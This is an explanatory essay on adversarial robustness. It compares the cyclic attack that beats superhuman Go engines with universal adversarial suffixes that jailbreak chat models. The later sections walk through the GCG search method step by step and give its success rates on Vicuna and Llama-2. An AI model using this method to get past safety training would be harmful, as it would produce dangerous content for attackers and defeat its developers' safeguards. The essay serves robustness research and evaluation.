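# Universal adversarial suffixes and the claim that broad pretraining makes language models robust

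## What does it mean to say that broad training protects a model from blind spots?

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, often gibberish, that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make a chat model answer it when the model would otherwise refuse. Researchers have found such strings by computer search since 2023, and a single one can work on many requests. A slightly older discovery concerns the board game Go, where programs far stronger than any human player lose to a simple strategy, the cyclic attack, which an amateur can learn. One explanation is that these programs learned the game only by playing against themselves. If narrow experience caused the weakness, then a model that has read a large part of the internet should have fewer weaknesses of this sort. Adversarial suffixes seem to be evidence against this.

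### How the two kinds of system learn

A modern Go engine such as KataGo, the strongest open-source program, combines a neural network with a search. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search then simulates many continuations, mostly from the moves the network rates highly. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, the number of positions the engine examines before it moves.

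*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes self-play training as a loop. The engine plays many games against a copy of itself. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the moves the search settled on, and its predicted results are closer to the actual ones. A better network makes the search stronger, which provides better targets for the next round. Because both players improve together, the opponent is always suitably difficult, but it is also always the same kind of opponent.

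Developers train a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a network processes a corpus of web pages, books, code and other text, and at each point outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that followed in the text. Pretraining is broad when the corpus is very large and varied. The resulting model will continue almost any text plausibly, including a request for instructions for a crime. The second stage, safety training, uses far less data. Developers show the model examples of good refusals, or reward the replies that human raters prefer, until it declines harmful requests and answers the rest.

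### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial input is an input chosen to make a system fail. Gleave and colleagues mention imperceptible static in an image and a distracting sentence in a paragraph, either of which can wreck a model's performance without affecting people's. A blind spot is a whole class of inputs on which an otherwise strong system fails badly and repeatably. For example, a strong Go program has a blind spot if an opponent can use the same recipe to beat it game after game, rather than just once.

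A suffix is universal if the same string works on many different prompts to the same model. It transfers if it also works on a model that the attacker didn't use to build it. A string can have either property without the other.

Transfer matters because attackers have different levels of access to a model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, adds "gray box" for an attacker who can query a system freely but cannot look inside, which is roughly the access the Go attackers had. A company can prevent direct white-box attacks by keeping its weights secret, but this gives little protection if a string built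 on a freely available model also works on the company's model.

Researchers usually measure robustness to these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack produces the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses 100 harmful requests but answers 60 of them with a suffix attached, the rate is 60 per cent. The rate depends on who or what judges whether a reply is harmful, since a model may agree to a request and then write nothing useful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move to language models has made these problems harder. Progress had already been slow for a decade, even on "toy" problems such as small changes to an image, and weak evaluations often held it back.

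### Average cases and worst cases

For a program that labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, average performance is its accuracy on new film reviews of the kind it learned from. Its accuracy on restaurant reviews shows how robust it is to a natural distribution shift, a change in inputs that arises without an attacker. An attacker might instead try thousands of phrases at the end of one unfavourable review until the program labels it favourable. Worst-case robustness concerns whether such a phrase exists and how much work it takes to find. The research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) treats withstanding rare, unusual events as a separate problem from resisting adversaries.

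A system can perform well on average and still have a blind spot. If a class of inputs makes up a fraction *p* of everything the system meets, failing on all of them adds at most *p* to its average error. In the forum discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that the large rings of stones that the cyclic attack depends on probably occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. An engine that lost all of those games would lose at most one more game in a thousand, so training that rewards average success would do little to correct the weakness. But an attacker can steer every game towards a ring, which brings *p* close to 1 for the engine.

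### Why breadth might help

The argument for broad training starts from the narrowness of self-play, in which a Go engine meets only the positions that its own habits lead to. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest that a single opponent "identical in strength and reasoning process" may discourage exploration, and they list diversity in training as one of two gaps that their experiments exposed. The network can keep a wrong rule about unfamiliar positions indefinitely, because nothing in training penalises it. Internet text, by contrast, comes from a vast number of people with different purposes, dialects and degrees of competence, and it includes quarrels, lies, typing errors and corrupted files. Fewer kinds of input should fall outside such a corpus, so fewer blind spots should remain.

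The breadth hypothesis, the claim that broad pretraining protects a model from exploitable blind spots, conflates two mechanisms. One is coverage, which means that the corpus contains something close to an attacker's input. The other is that varied data force the network to learn better rules, because a shortcut that works on one part of the data fails on another. A better rule may hold even for inputs unlike anything in the corpus. Coverage offers little protection against gibberish suffixes, because hardly anyone writes such strings and they are very unlikely to appear in any collection of human text. The hypothesis therefore has to rest mainly on better rules.

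People can hold it in a strong, a moderate or a limited version, and the same experiment may refute one and leave another untouched.

In its strong form, the claim is that a broadly pretrained model has no exploits that are easy to find. A single exploit that is easy to find and works repeatedly refutes it, provided that people agree on what counts as easy. For Go, Tseng and colleagues compare the computing power needed to train an attacker with the power that went into the engine under attack. Research on language models has no equally settled measure.

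The moderate version of the claim is that exploits become rarer or require more effort as pretraining becomes broader. No single exploit, however spectacular, counts against this claim, because it is about a trend. Evidence against it would come from comparing models that differ only in the breadth of their pretraining and finding that the broader ones are just as easy to exploit. Such comparisons are hard to arrange because developers usually enlarge the model and the corpus together, and change the safety training as well.

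The limited version of the claim covers only inputs that arise without an attacker, so adversarial suffixes are irrelevant to it. It would be doubtful if broadly pretrained models lost as much accuracy as narrowly trained ones when the topic, dialect or source of the text changed.

### Who holds the hypothesis

The strong version of the claim is best understood as an inference from the self-play explanation of the Go results, but Tseng and colleagues, who offered that explanation, did not draw this inference. They call self-play "a likely remaining candidate" for the cause, leave open the possibility that deep learning in general is at fault, and expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications than in Go.

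The closest written statement of this claim is in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which grants that more general systems might be robust even though narrow superhuman ones are not. The essay is doubtful, because language models were the most general systems at the time and earlier work had found them exploitable even after heavy training against attacks. It still gives a 20 per cent chance that somebody solves adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45 per cent chance that somebody solves it later, and a 35 per cent chance that nobody does.

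A more common belief is that scale makes models robust. Adam Gleave, who led the Go research, described this belief in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a Reddit thread started by xutw21. He wrote that many "scaling adherents" he had spoken to held some version of the view that once a large enough network reaches human-level performance on average, it automatically has human-level robustness too, because it has learned the right representation. This is a second-hand account from an opponent of the view, and it concerns size more than variety. But the breadth hypothesis also depends on the network learning the right representation.

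Gleave himself had given the idea some credit. In the comments under the LessWrong copy of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, he cited results in which more pretraining data made image classifiers less vulnerable, but wrote that the Go experiments had made him expect less from scale. Before the project, about half of the people who volunteered an opinion had told him he was extremely unlikely to find such a flaw. In his talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, he acknowledges the case for optimism. Thousands of papers have not fixed adversarial examples, but more computing power and data have solved other problems that researchers had failed to solve for more than a decade.

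The published research on pretraining mostly supports the limited version of the claim. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) offers diverse pretraining data as "one partial explanation" of why pretrained language models handle natural shifts better. It also states that adversarial examples exist for all language models, though some models are more fragile than others. A theoretical argument in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023) supports a similar conclusion for image models. When a large pretrained "teacher" guides another model's training, a robust result is more likely if the teacher was trained on a larger and more diverse dataset. The gain may be slight when the test data closely resemble the training data.

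Fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to a particular task, can remove the robustness gained from broad pretraining, at least in the setting that Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues studied in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021). They followed pretrained models through fine-tuning and measured their "effective robustness". Accuracy on shifted data normally rises linearly with accuracy on familiar data, and a model has effective robustness if its accuracy on shifted data is higher than expected from this trend. Models with larger pretraining datasets did have effective robustness during fine-tuning, more so when the data were more diverse, but the advantage had vanished by the time fine-tuning converged.

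The best early evidence for the moderate version comes from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019), which found that pretraining greatly improved results on several tests, including tests with adversarial examples. Its main improvement in adversarial robustness, about ten percentage points over the previous best, used adversarial pretraining, which includes attacks in the pretraining stage, so varied data alone did not produce that gain.

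### The argument from suffixes

Against all this stands a short argument:

1. The chat models that suffixes defeat had broad pretraining.
2. Cheap universal exploits against those models exist, namely the suffixes.
3. These exploits are blind spots of the kind that broad pretraining should have removed.
4. So broad pretraining does not prevent such blind spots.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion contradicts only the strong version. And each premise leaves room for dispute.

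The models in premise 1 learned from an enormous corpus. A defender of the breadth hypothesis can reply that the corpus was still narrow in the one respect that mattered, because even varied human writing does not cover the range of possible token strings. But by that standard no collection of human text is broad, so the hypothesis no longer predicts anything about existing chat models.

The words "cheap" and "universal" in premise 2 are doubtful. The Go attackers never saw KataGo's weights, but they used 14 per cent as much compute to train their cyclic attacker as was used to train KataGo. A suffix search may need far less compute but far more access to the model, and it is not obvious how to weigh compute against access. Universality is also a matter of degree, since a suffix may work on most requests to one model but few requests to its successor.

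The argument depends most on premise 3. Refusal comes largely from safety training, which is narrow. If a suffix switches off refusal but leaves the model's other abilities intact, the fault may lie in safety training rather than pretraining. Someone who thinks broad training protects models could even cite the result as another case of narrow training leaving gaps. Suffixes would be evidence against broad pretraining only if they exploited something that pretraining taught the model or failed to teach it.

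## How does the cyclic attack beat Go engines, and is self-play to blame?

The main argument for the breadth hypothesis comes from an explanation of why Go engines failed, so it matters whether that explanation is right. The failure concerns the rule for capturing stones.

### Liberties and capture

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two adjacent stones share six. If a group encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, the opponent can never capture it, because that would take two stones in one turn. The player who controls more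 of the board at the end wins.

Good players rarely play a capture out to the end. If a group has no way to survive, both sides treat it as dead and play elsewhere. Much of the game is therefore judging which groups are dead and which are safe.

### The attack, move by move

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) analyse a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White, the attacking program, opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20, White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board that would normally be considered dead. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and left the centre to Black. Black's stones gradually formed a ring around the small group. At move 74, White began to surround the ring from outside, which took more than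 100 moves.

Until White's move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could have saved the ring with simple moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found, but it played elsewhere. After move 189, both the ring and the game were lost. In most games of this kind, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for almost the whole game, and often collapses just one move before the capture.

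### How the researchers found it

This strategy emerged when Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The training resembled KataGo's own, with two changes. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random play against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold.

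This procedure first found a cruder weakness. KataGo would pass too early, which ended the game while it was behind on points under the rules used for computer Go. The researchers added a hard-coded rule against such passes and trained a second adversary, which found the cyclic attack. Training the second adversary used about 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo, compared with 0.13 per cent for the first.

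The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, but the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. When KataGo used ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. More search does help KataGo. The researchers chose ten positions in which it had missed its last chance to win at 1,600 visits, and it found a winning move in eight of them at 500,000 visits. But an adversary trained against deeper search learned to set traps that take longer to close. In five positions from games this adversary won against KataGo at one million visits, KataGo did not find the right move even with a billion visits.

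The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo, though Wang and colleagues doubt this made much difference. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and novices beat the adversary. The researchers looked for this circular pattern because a program that beat KataGo simply by playing better Go would not have revealed a specific weakness.

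People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, studied records of the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a lead with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source engine, at 100,000 visits. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, also lists six wins in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Replaying a fixed sequence of moves could not have produced these wins, so the weakness must cover a wide range of positions.

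The adversary itself did much worse against engines it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000 simulations per move. These rates are low, but a beginner should win no games against engines that the best humans almost never beat. In the forum discussion that Wu contributed to, Tony Wang calculated that someone who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the 250 best players in the world. The adversary won these games with the same ring capture, even though its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than those of its actual opponent. The low rates may therefore be due to bad predictions as much as to these engines handling rings better than KataGo does. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings, and all three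 misjudged them badly.

### Wu's conjecture about counting

David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that these misjudgements come from how the network counts liberties. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer updates every point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours, so information from the other side of the board takes many layers to arrive. Wu suggests that the network learned to count liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. For example, a stone that receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own passes four to the west. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but on a ring the totals can travel all the way round, and the network counts the same liberties again.

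Suppose 20 black stones form a ring along the border of a rectangle five points by seven. A white group with two eyes is inside the ring, and White holds all but three of the points next to the outside of it. The ring has three liberties, so White needs three moves to capture it.

Suppose every black stone passes a running total in both directions at each step, adding its own liberties. In the first case, the ring is broken by changing one black stone that touches no liberty to white. The other 19 stones form a chain with two ends. However many steps follow, a stone receives at most the liberties on its left from one side and those on its right from the other. Adding its own liberties gives the correct total of three.

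The ring has no ends, so the totals keep circulating. After 20 steps, each total has gone round once, and a stone with no liberty of its own has received a count of six, three from each direction. After 40 steps, the count is 12. A player who believed that count would see no reason to defend the group, even though it was three moves from capture.

Under the correct rule, the network has to track which points it has already counted, which requires more memory and is harder to learn. Wu thinks that training did little to reward learning it, because large vulnerable rings are so rare in ordinary games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, should cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can recognise them.

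This explanation is a conjecture. Wu said he was more than 70 per cent confident that the combination of convolution and scarce data was the main reason, and that he had no direct confirmation of the counting rule. There is good indirect evidence that the ring itself matters. Wu found that the misjudgement disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the inner group remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues opened the ring by changing the colour of one or two stones, without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently. The change showed up most clearly in a few channels of layer 26, and later training on ring positions altered the same channels. But none of this shows that the network double-counts, because a network that had simply learned to treat closed loops as safe would probably respond in the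 same way.

### Three attempts at a repair

Wu and the researchers have since tried to remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, training new adversaries against each defended engine. The table gives the results and the number of visits the engine used, because a win over an engine that barely searches means much less. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

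| Defended engine | Attack | Engine's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with seeded positions, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with seeded positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
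| KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training | The same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic adversary | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

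Wu introduced the first defence in December 2022, when he began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions with rings already on the board, many of which he had prepared by hand. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network at only 32 visits. But adversaries that trained further against the new networks found different rings that still worked. One found a weakness that doesn't involve a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. In February 2024 Wu added positions from two of these newer attacks, and the next adversary found a larger, oblong ring.

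For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. Each version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained against. But each new adversary usually found another winning variant of the ring. To a human, the variants look much alike and are equally easy to defend against. The separately trained adversary in the table needed less than 5 per cent of the defended engine's training compute. It rarely won at 4,096 visits, though, so the defence did make attacks harder.

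The third defence tested Wu's suspicion about convolution. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which information can pass directly between distant parts of the board within one layer, and trained it only on self-play games. At 32,768 visits, the engine plays at about the level of the best human professionals, and at 65,536 it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost to ring attacks, and even the original adversary, which had never played this engine or a similar one, won a few games.

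This rules out convolution as the sole cause, because an engine without it has the same weakness. Convolution could still make the weakness worse. The transformer's training took 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 15,000 for the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would learn to handle rings. The result undercuts the most specific part of Wu's explanation, which is message passing between neighbouring points. His more general claim, that networks learn a simpler rule when the data rarely penalise it, could also be true of a transformer.

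*Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, describes a further weakness that seems to persist despite the change of architecture. The engine's one loss to a professional began in the "flying dagger", a complicated corner pattern that earlier Go engines also handled badly. KataGo had overcome this problem by training on hand-made positions, but the transformer was not trained on them.

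### Self-play and the alternatives

Tseng and colleagues came to suspect self-play by ruling out other causes. This argument is weak because they have not ruled out deep learning in general, and every engine they trained or attacked was trained in much the same way. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but this guarantee does not extend to practical training.

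The networks' predictions are more direct evidence that experience matters. In 250 games against the adversary that exploited early passes, KataGo's network always predicted a chance of winning above 99.5 per cent after KataGo's last move, but KataGo won only 1.2 per cent of the games. The adversary's network, which follows KataGo's design, predicted on average a 98.6 per cent chance of winning and won 98.8 per cent of the games. So networks of this design can judge such positions if they have trained on them. The same seems at least partly true of rings, since Wu reported that two months of seeded games had dramatically changed KataGo's predictions for many ring positions, and that the predictions were still improving.

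But an engine trained on human professional games instead of its own would also have seen hardly any rings. According to Wu, a notable ring comes up in top professional play only every few years. The rarity of rings therefore explains the engines' inexperience with them at least as well as self-play does. This weakens the attack as evidence for the breadth hypothesis, because even a varied collection of ordinary human games would contain few rings.

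Rarity cannot be the whole explanation either. Human amateurs seldom see large rings, yet they count the liberties correctly because they know what a liberty is and can apply the definition to a group of any shape. KataGo saw a great many rings over nine rounds of adversarial training and still lost to new variants. It seems to have learned about particular rings without learning the general rule. One participant in the discussion with Wu suggested that a network unable to represent rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, lose to a ring in the next, learn to avoid that one, and forget the first. On this view, the architecture and the training are both at fault. Tseng and colleagues are more hopeful, and think training against a large enough collection of attacks might give full protection.

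Simpler games allow a cleaner test, because a computer can work out the correct move in every position. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained a program by self-play on Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The solution is to write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even. After the journal *Machine Learning* published the study, it received wider attention through Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026), which also discussed the weaknesses in Go.

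With five heaps, the network told winning positions from losing ones about 90 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to a little over 60 per cent with six heaps, and with seven it was no better than guessing. Some errors were extreme even with five heaps. When the heaps held 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters, the only winning move was to take seven from the last heap. The network gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight, and more than four million simulations did not correct this.

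Two control experiments suggest that self-play was not the main problem. Zhou and Riis first replaced the networks with lookup tables that store a separate entry for every position, and kept the rest of the training the same. On the five-heap game, the tables chose moves with about 80 per cent accuracy, roughly twice that of the network. Zhou and Riis then changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which removes the need to judge parity (whether a number is odd or even). The network found the best strategy for this version within ten rounds of training. They conclude that neural networks have trouble learning parity, which depends on every heap at once.

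These controls provide less evidence about Go than they seem to. The researchers used a board small enough for training to visit the whole range of positions repeatedly, so that poor exploration could not be the obstacle. But the complaint against self-play in Go is that it leaves most positions unexplored. The experiments show that a network can fail even when exploration is thorough, but they don't rule out poor exploration as a cause of failure in Go.

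Newer results from Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, point more towards the training. They used Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which each player removes a square from a grid together with everything below it and to its right, and the player who has to take the poisoned corner loses. They compared ordinary self-play with a version in which the network also learned from correct moves supplied by a solver. Both versions used the same search method and generated games in the same way. On a 10-by-11 Chomp board, ordinary self-play produced no perfect games in 60 attempts, while the version trained with the solver produced 60. On a 9-by-10 board, the figures were 0 and 34. Neither version played a perfect game of Connect Four, but the solver's help raised the share of correct moves from 78.5 to 84.9 per cent.

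In Chomp, then, the network could play much better than ordinary self-play had taught it to. Kong and colleagues call the standard training signal a "plausible bottleneck", which fits the case against self-play better than the Nim results do. But the improvement doesn't show that more varied opponents would have helped, because the solver provides perfect answers, which no collection of games between fallible players could do. Both studies also measured mistakes by comparison with perfect play and did not train an adversary to exploit them, so we can't tell from either how many of those mistakes would amount to a blind spot like the one in Go.

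The evidence best fits the explanation that networks tend to learn a simple rule that fails on rings, and that training with few rings does little to correct it. Self-play is one form of such training, but nothing so far shows that it is worse in this respect than learning from human games. To test this, researchers would need to train equally strong engines in different ways and attack each with the same effort. An engine trained against a population of different opponents, a method Tseng and colleagues suggest, would be a good candidate for the comparison.

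## How is a universal adversarial suffix found?

Automated search against a fixed opponent produced both the cyclic attack on Go engines and the best-known suffixes against chat models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a white-box search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The models tested are now several generations old, so the success rates below don't describe current systems.

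### The objective

In a chat model's input, the developer's instructions usually come before the user's message, and a marker that opens the assistant's reply comes after it. An attacker controls only the message. GCG leaves the request in the message unchanged and adds a string of tokens (20 in the main experiments) that the search can change.

The search needs a measure of how well each suffix works. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model begins its response with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request, because a model that has begun this way usually goes on to answer. The probability of a particular harmful answer would be a worse measure, since most requests have many possible answers and the attacker might pick an unlikely one. It would also tie the suffix to a single request. The restatement matters because a suffix that told the model to forget the request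 and tell a joke would also produce "Sure".

Let *x* be the request, *s* the suffix, and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ the tokens of the desired opening. The model produces one token at a time, so the probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The search tries to minimise the negative logarithm of this product, known as the loss:

*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*t*₁ | *x*, *s*) − log *p*(*t*₂ | *x*, *s*, *t*₁) − … − log *p*(*t*ₙ | *x*, *s*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

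For example, if an opening has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its loss, using natural logarithms, is 1.02. An opening that was certain to appear would have a loss of zero.

### Searching over words

An attacker altering an image can make each pixel slightly lighter or darker and follow the gradient towards a lower loss. Text can't be adjusted this way, because there are no intermediate values between two tokens in the vocabulary. Llama-2, one of the models in the study, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Testing every way of replacing a single token in one of these suffixes would take about 640,000 runs of the model.

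GCG gets round this by using the gradient to shortlist replacements. A program can represent each token as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The network's operations on this list are smooth, so the program can calculate how the loss would change if the 1 shrank a little and another entry grew a little. One gradient calculation estimates the effect of every possible replacement at every position. *HotFlip* (2017) had already used such estimates to fool programs that classify text.

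Each round of GCG then has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient, and list the most promising replacements for each position.
2. Pick a random batch of single replacements from these lists, and run the model to find the exact loss for each.
3. Adopt the replacement with the lowest exact loss, and start the next round from the new suffix.

The method is "greedy" because it always takes the best immediate step, and "coordinate" refers to changing one position at a time.

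### A toy example

Suppose someone wants a model to begin its reply with "Ahoy" instead of "Hello". The suffix has two positions, each holding "lamp", "boat" or "rope", and it starts as "lamp lamp". With this suffix the probability of "Ahoy" is 0.05, so the loss is 3.00. The table shows invented numbers for the four ways to replace one word.

| Replacement | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact probability of "Ahoy" | Exact loss |
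|---|---|---|---|
| "boat" in position 1 | 1.20 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| "rope" in position 1 | 2.10 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| "boat" in position 2 | 1.80 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| "rope" in position 2 | 3.70 | 0.04 | 3.22 |

Suppose the shortlist keeps the two words with the lowest estimates at each position. These are "boat" and "rope" in position 1, and "boat" and the existing "lamp" in position 2, since keeping "lamp" leaves the loss at 3.00. That leaves three changes to test. "Rope" in position 1 has the lowest exact loss, so the suffix becomes "rope lamp" and the probability of "Ahoy" rises from 0.05 to 0.20.

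Choosing by the gradient alone would have put "boat" in position 1 and increased the loss. The gradient measures the slope at the starting point, as if a position could hold 99 per cent "lamp" and 1 per cent "boat". If we could blend the two words like this, the loss would fall at first, perhaps to about 2.65 some two-fifths of the way across, and then climb to 3.51 at "boat" itself. But a real replacement changes the whole word. Exact tests avoid this mistake, and with only four replacements they would be enough on their own. Testing 640,000 would take far too long, so GCG also needs the shortlist.

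GCG differs from its predecessors in how it chooses a replacement. As Zou and colleagues describe it, *HotFlip* always made the replacement with the best estimate, which in this example is "boat" in position 1. *AutoPrompt* (2020), a method for probing the knowledge in earlier language models, tested several candidates exactly, but only at one position, which it chose in advance. If it had chosen position 2, it would have picked "boat" there. GCG draws its candidates from all positions at once. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change, but it made a large difference on the harder of their two models.

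### From one request to many

To make a suffix universal, the researchers added up the losses for several requests, each with its own affirmative opening, and searched for one suffix that made the total small. Suppose the toy model receives a second request, for which "lamp lamp" also gives a loss of 3.00. Putting "rope" in position 1 raises the second loss to 3.91, while putting "boat" in position 2 lowers it to 2.30. The total is 5.52 with "rope" and 4.83 with "boat". If "boat" in position 1 helps neither request, the search now chooses "boat" in position 2, although "rope" was much better for the first request alone.

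Adding requests therefore penalises replacements that depend on the wording of one request. The researchers began with a single request and added another each time the current suffix worked on all the earlier ones. This doesn't guarantee that the suffix will work on other requests, so they had to test that separately.

### The white-box results

For these tests, Zou and colleagues created a benchmark called AdvBench. One part has 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens each, and the attacker has to make the model output a string exactly. The other part has about 500 harmful behaviours, such as an instruction to write a tutorial on identity theft, and any reasonable attempt by the model to comply counts as a successful attack. The researchers wrote some examples by hand and generated more with an uncensored chat model.

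They attacked two open models with about seven billion weights each: Vicuna-7B, which its developers had trained partly on ChatGPT's replies, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Llama-2 was much more likely to refuse requests. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) later reported in *JailbreakBench* that it refused more than 60 per cent of 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics, while a larger version of Vicuna refused 9 per cent.

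In the main test of universality, the researchers optimised a single suffix for each model on 25 behaviours, then tried it unchanged on 100 others. The table compares GCG with AutoPrompt, the strongest of the three older methods they tested.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | One behaviour per suffix | One suffix, the 25 behaviours used in the search | One suffix, 100 held-out behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
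| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

On both models, GCG's suffix did almost as well on new behaviours as on the 25 used in the search, so it had not simply adapted to those requests. The held-out set was not fully independent, though. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 behaviours ask for bomb-making instructions. A random sample of 100 would typically include four or five of these. That is too few to explain success rates of 84 and 98 per cent, but the repetition makes the benchmark less varied than its size suggests.

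On Llama-2, suffixes made for a single behaviour succeeded only 56 per cent of the time, while a suffix made for 25 behaviours worked on 84 per cent of similar behaviours it was not made for. A suffix made for one behaviour should be at least as good at eliciting it as a suffix made for others, so the individual searches must often have missed suffixes that existed. A low attack success rate can therefore result from a poor search rather than a robust model.

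In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report that GCG took about 20 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor to produce a suffix for one behaviour on a model of this size. A search over 25 behaviours is longer, but still takes only a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining. Relative to the compute used to train the system under attack, the search takes far less than the cyclic attack did, though it needs the model's weights.

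### How to count a success

Zou and colleagues wrote that human judgement may be necessary to decide whether a model has really attempted a harmful behaviour. Later researchers also took a faster, automatic rule from their work, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This rule tends to overstate success, because a reply can contain none of these phrases and still be useless to the attacker.

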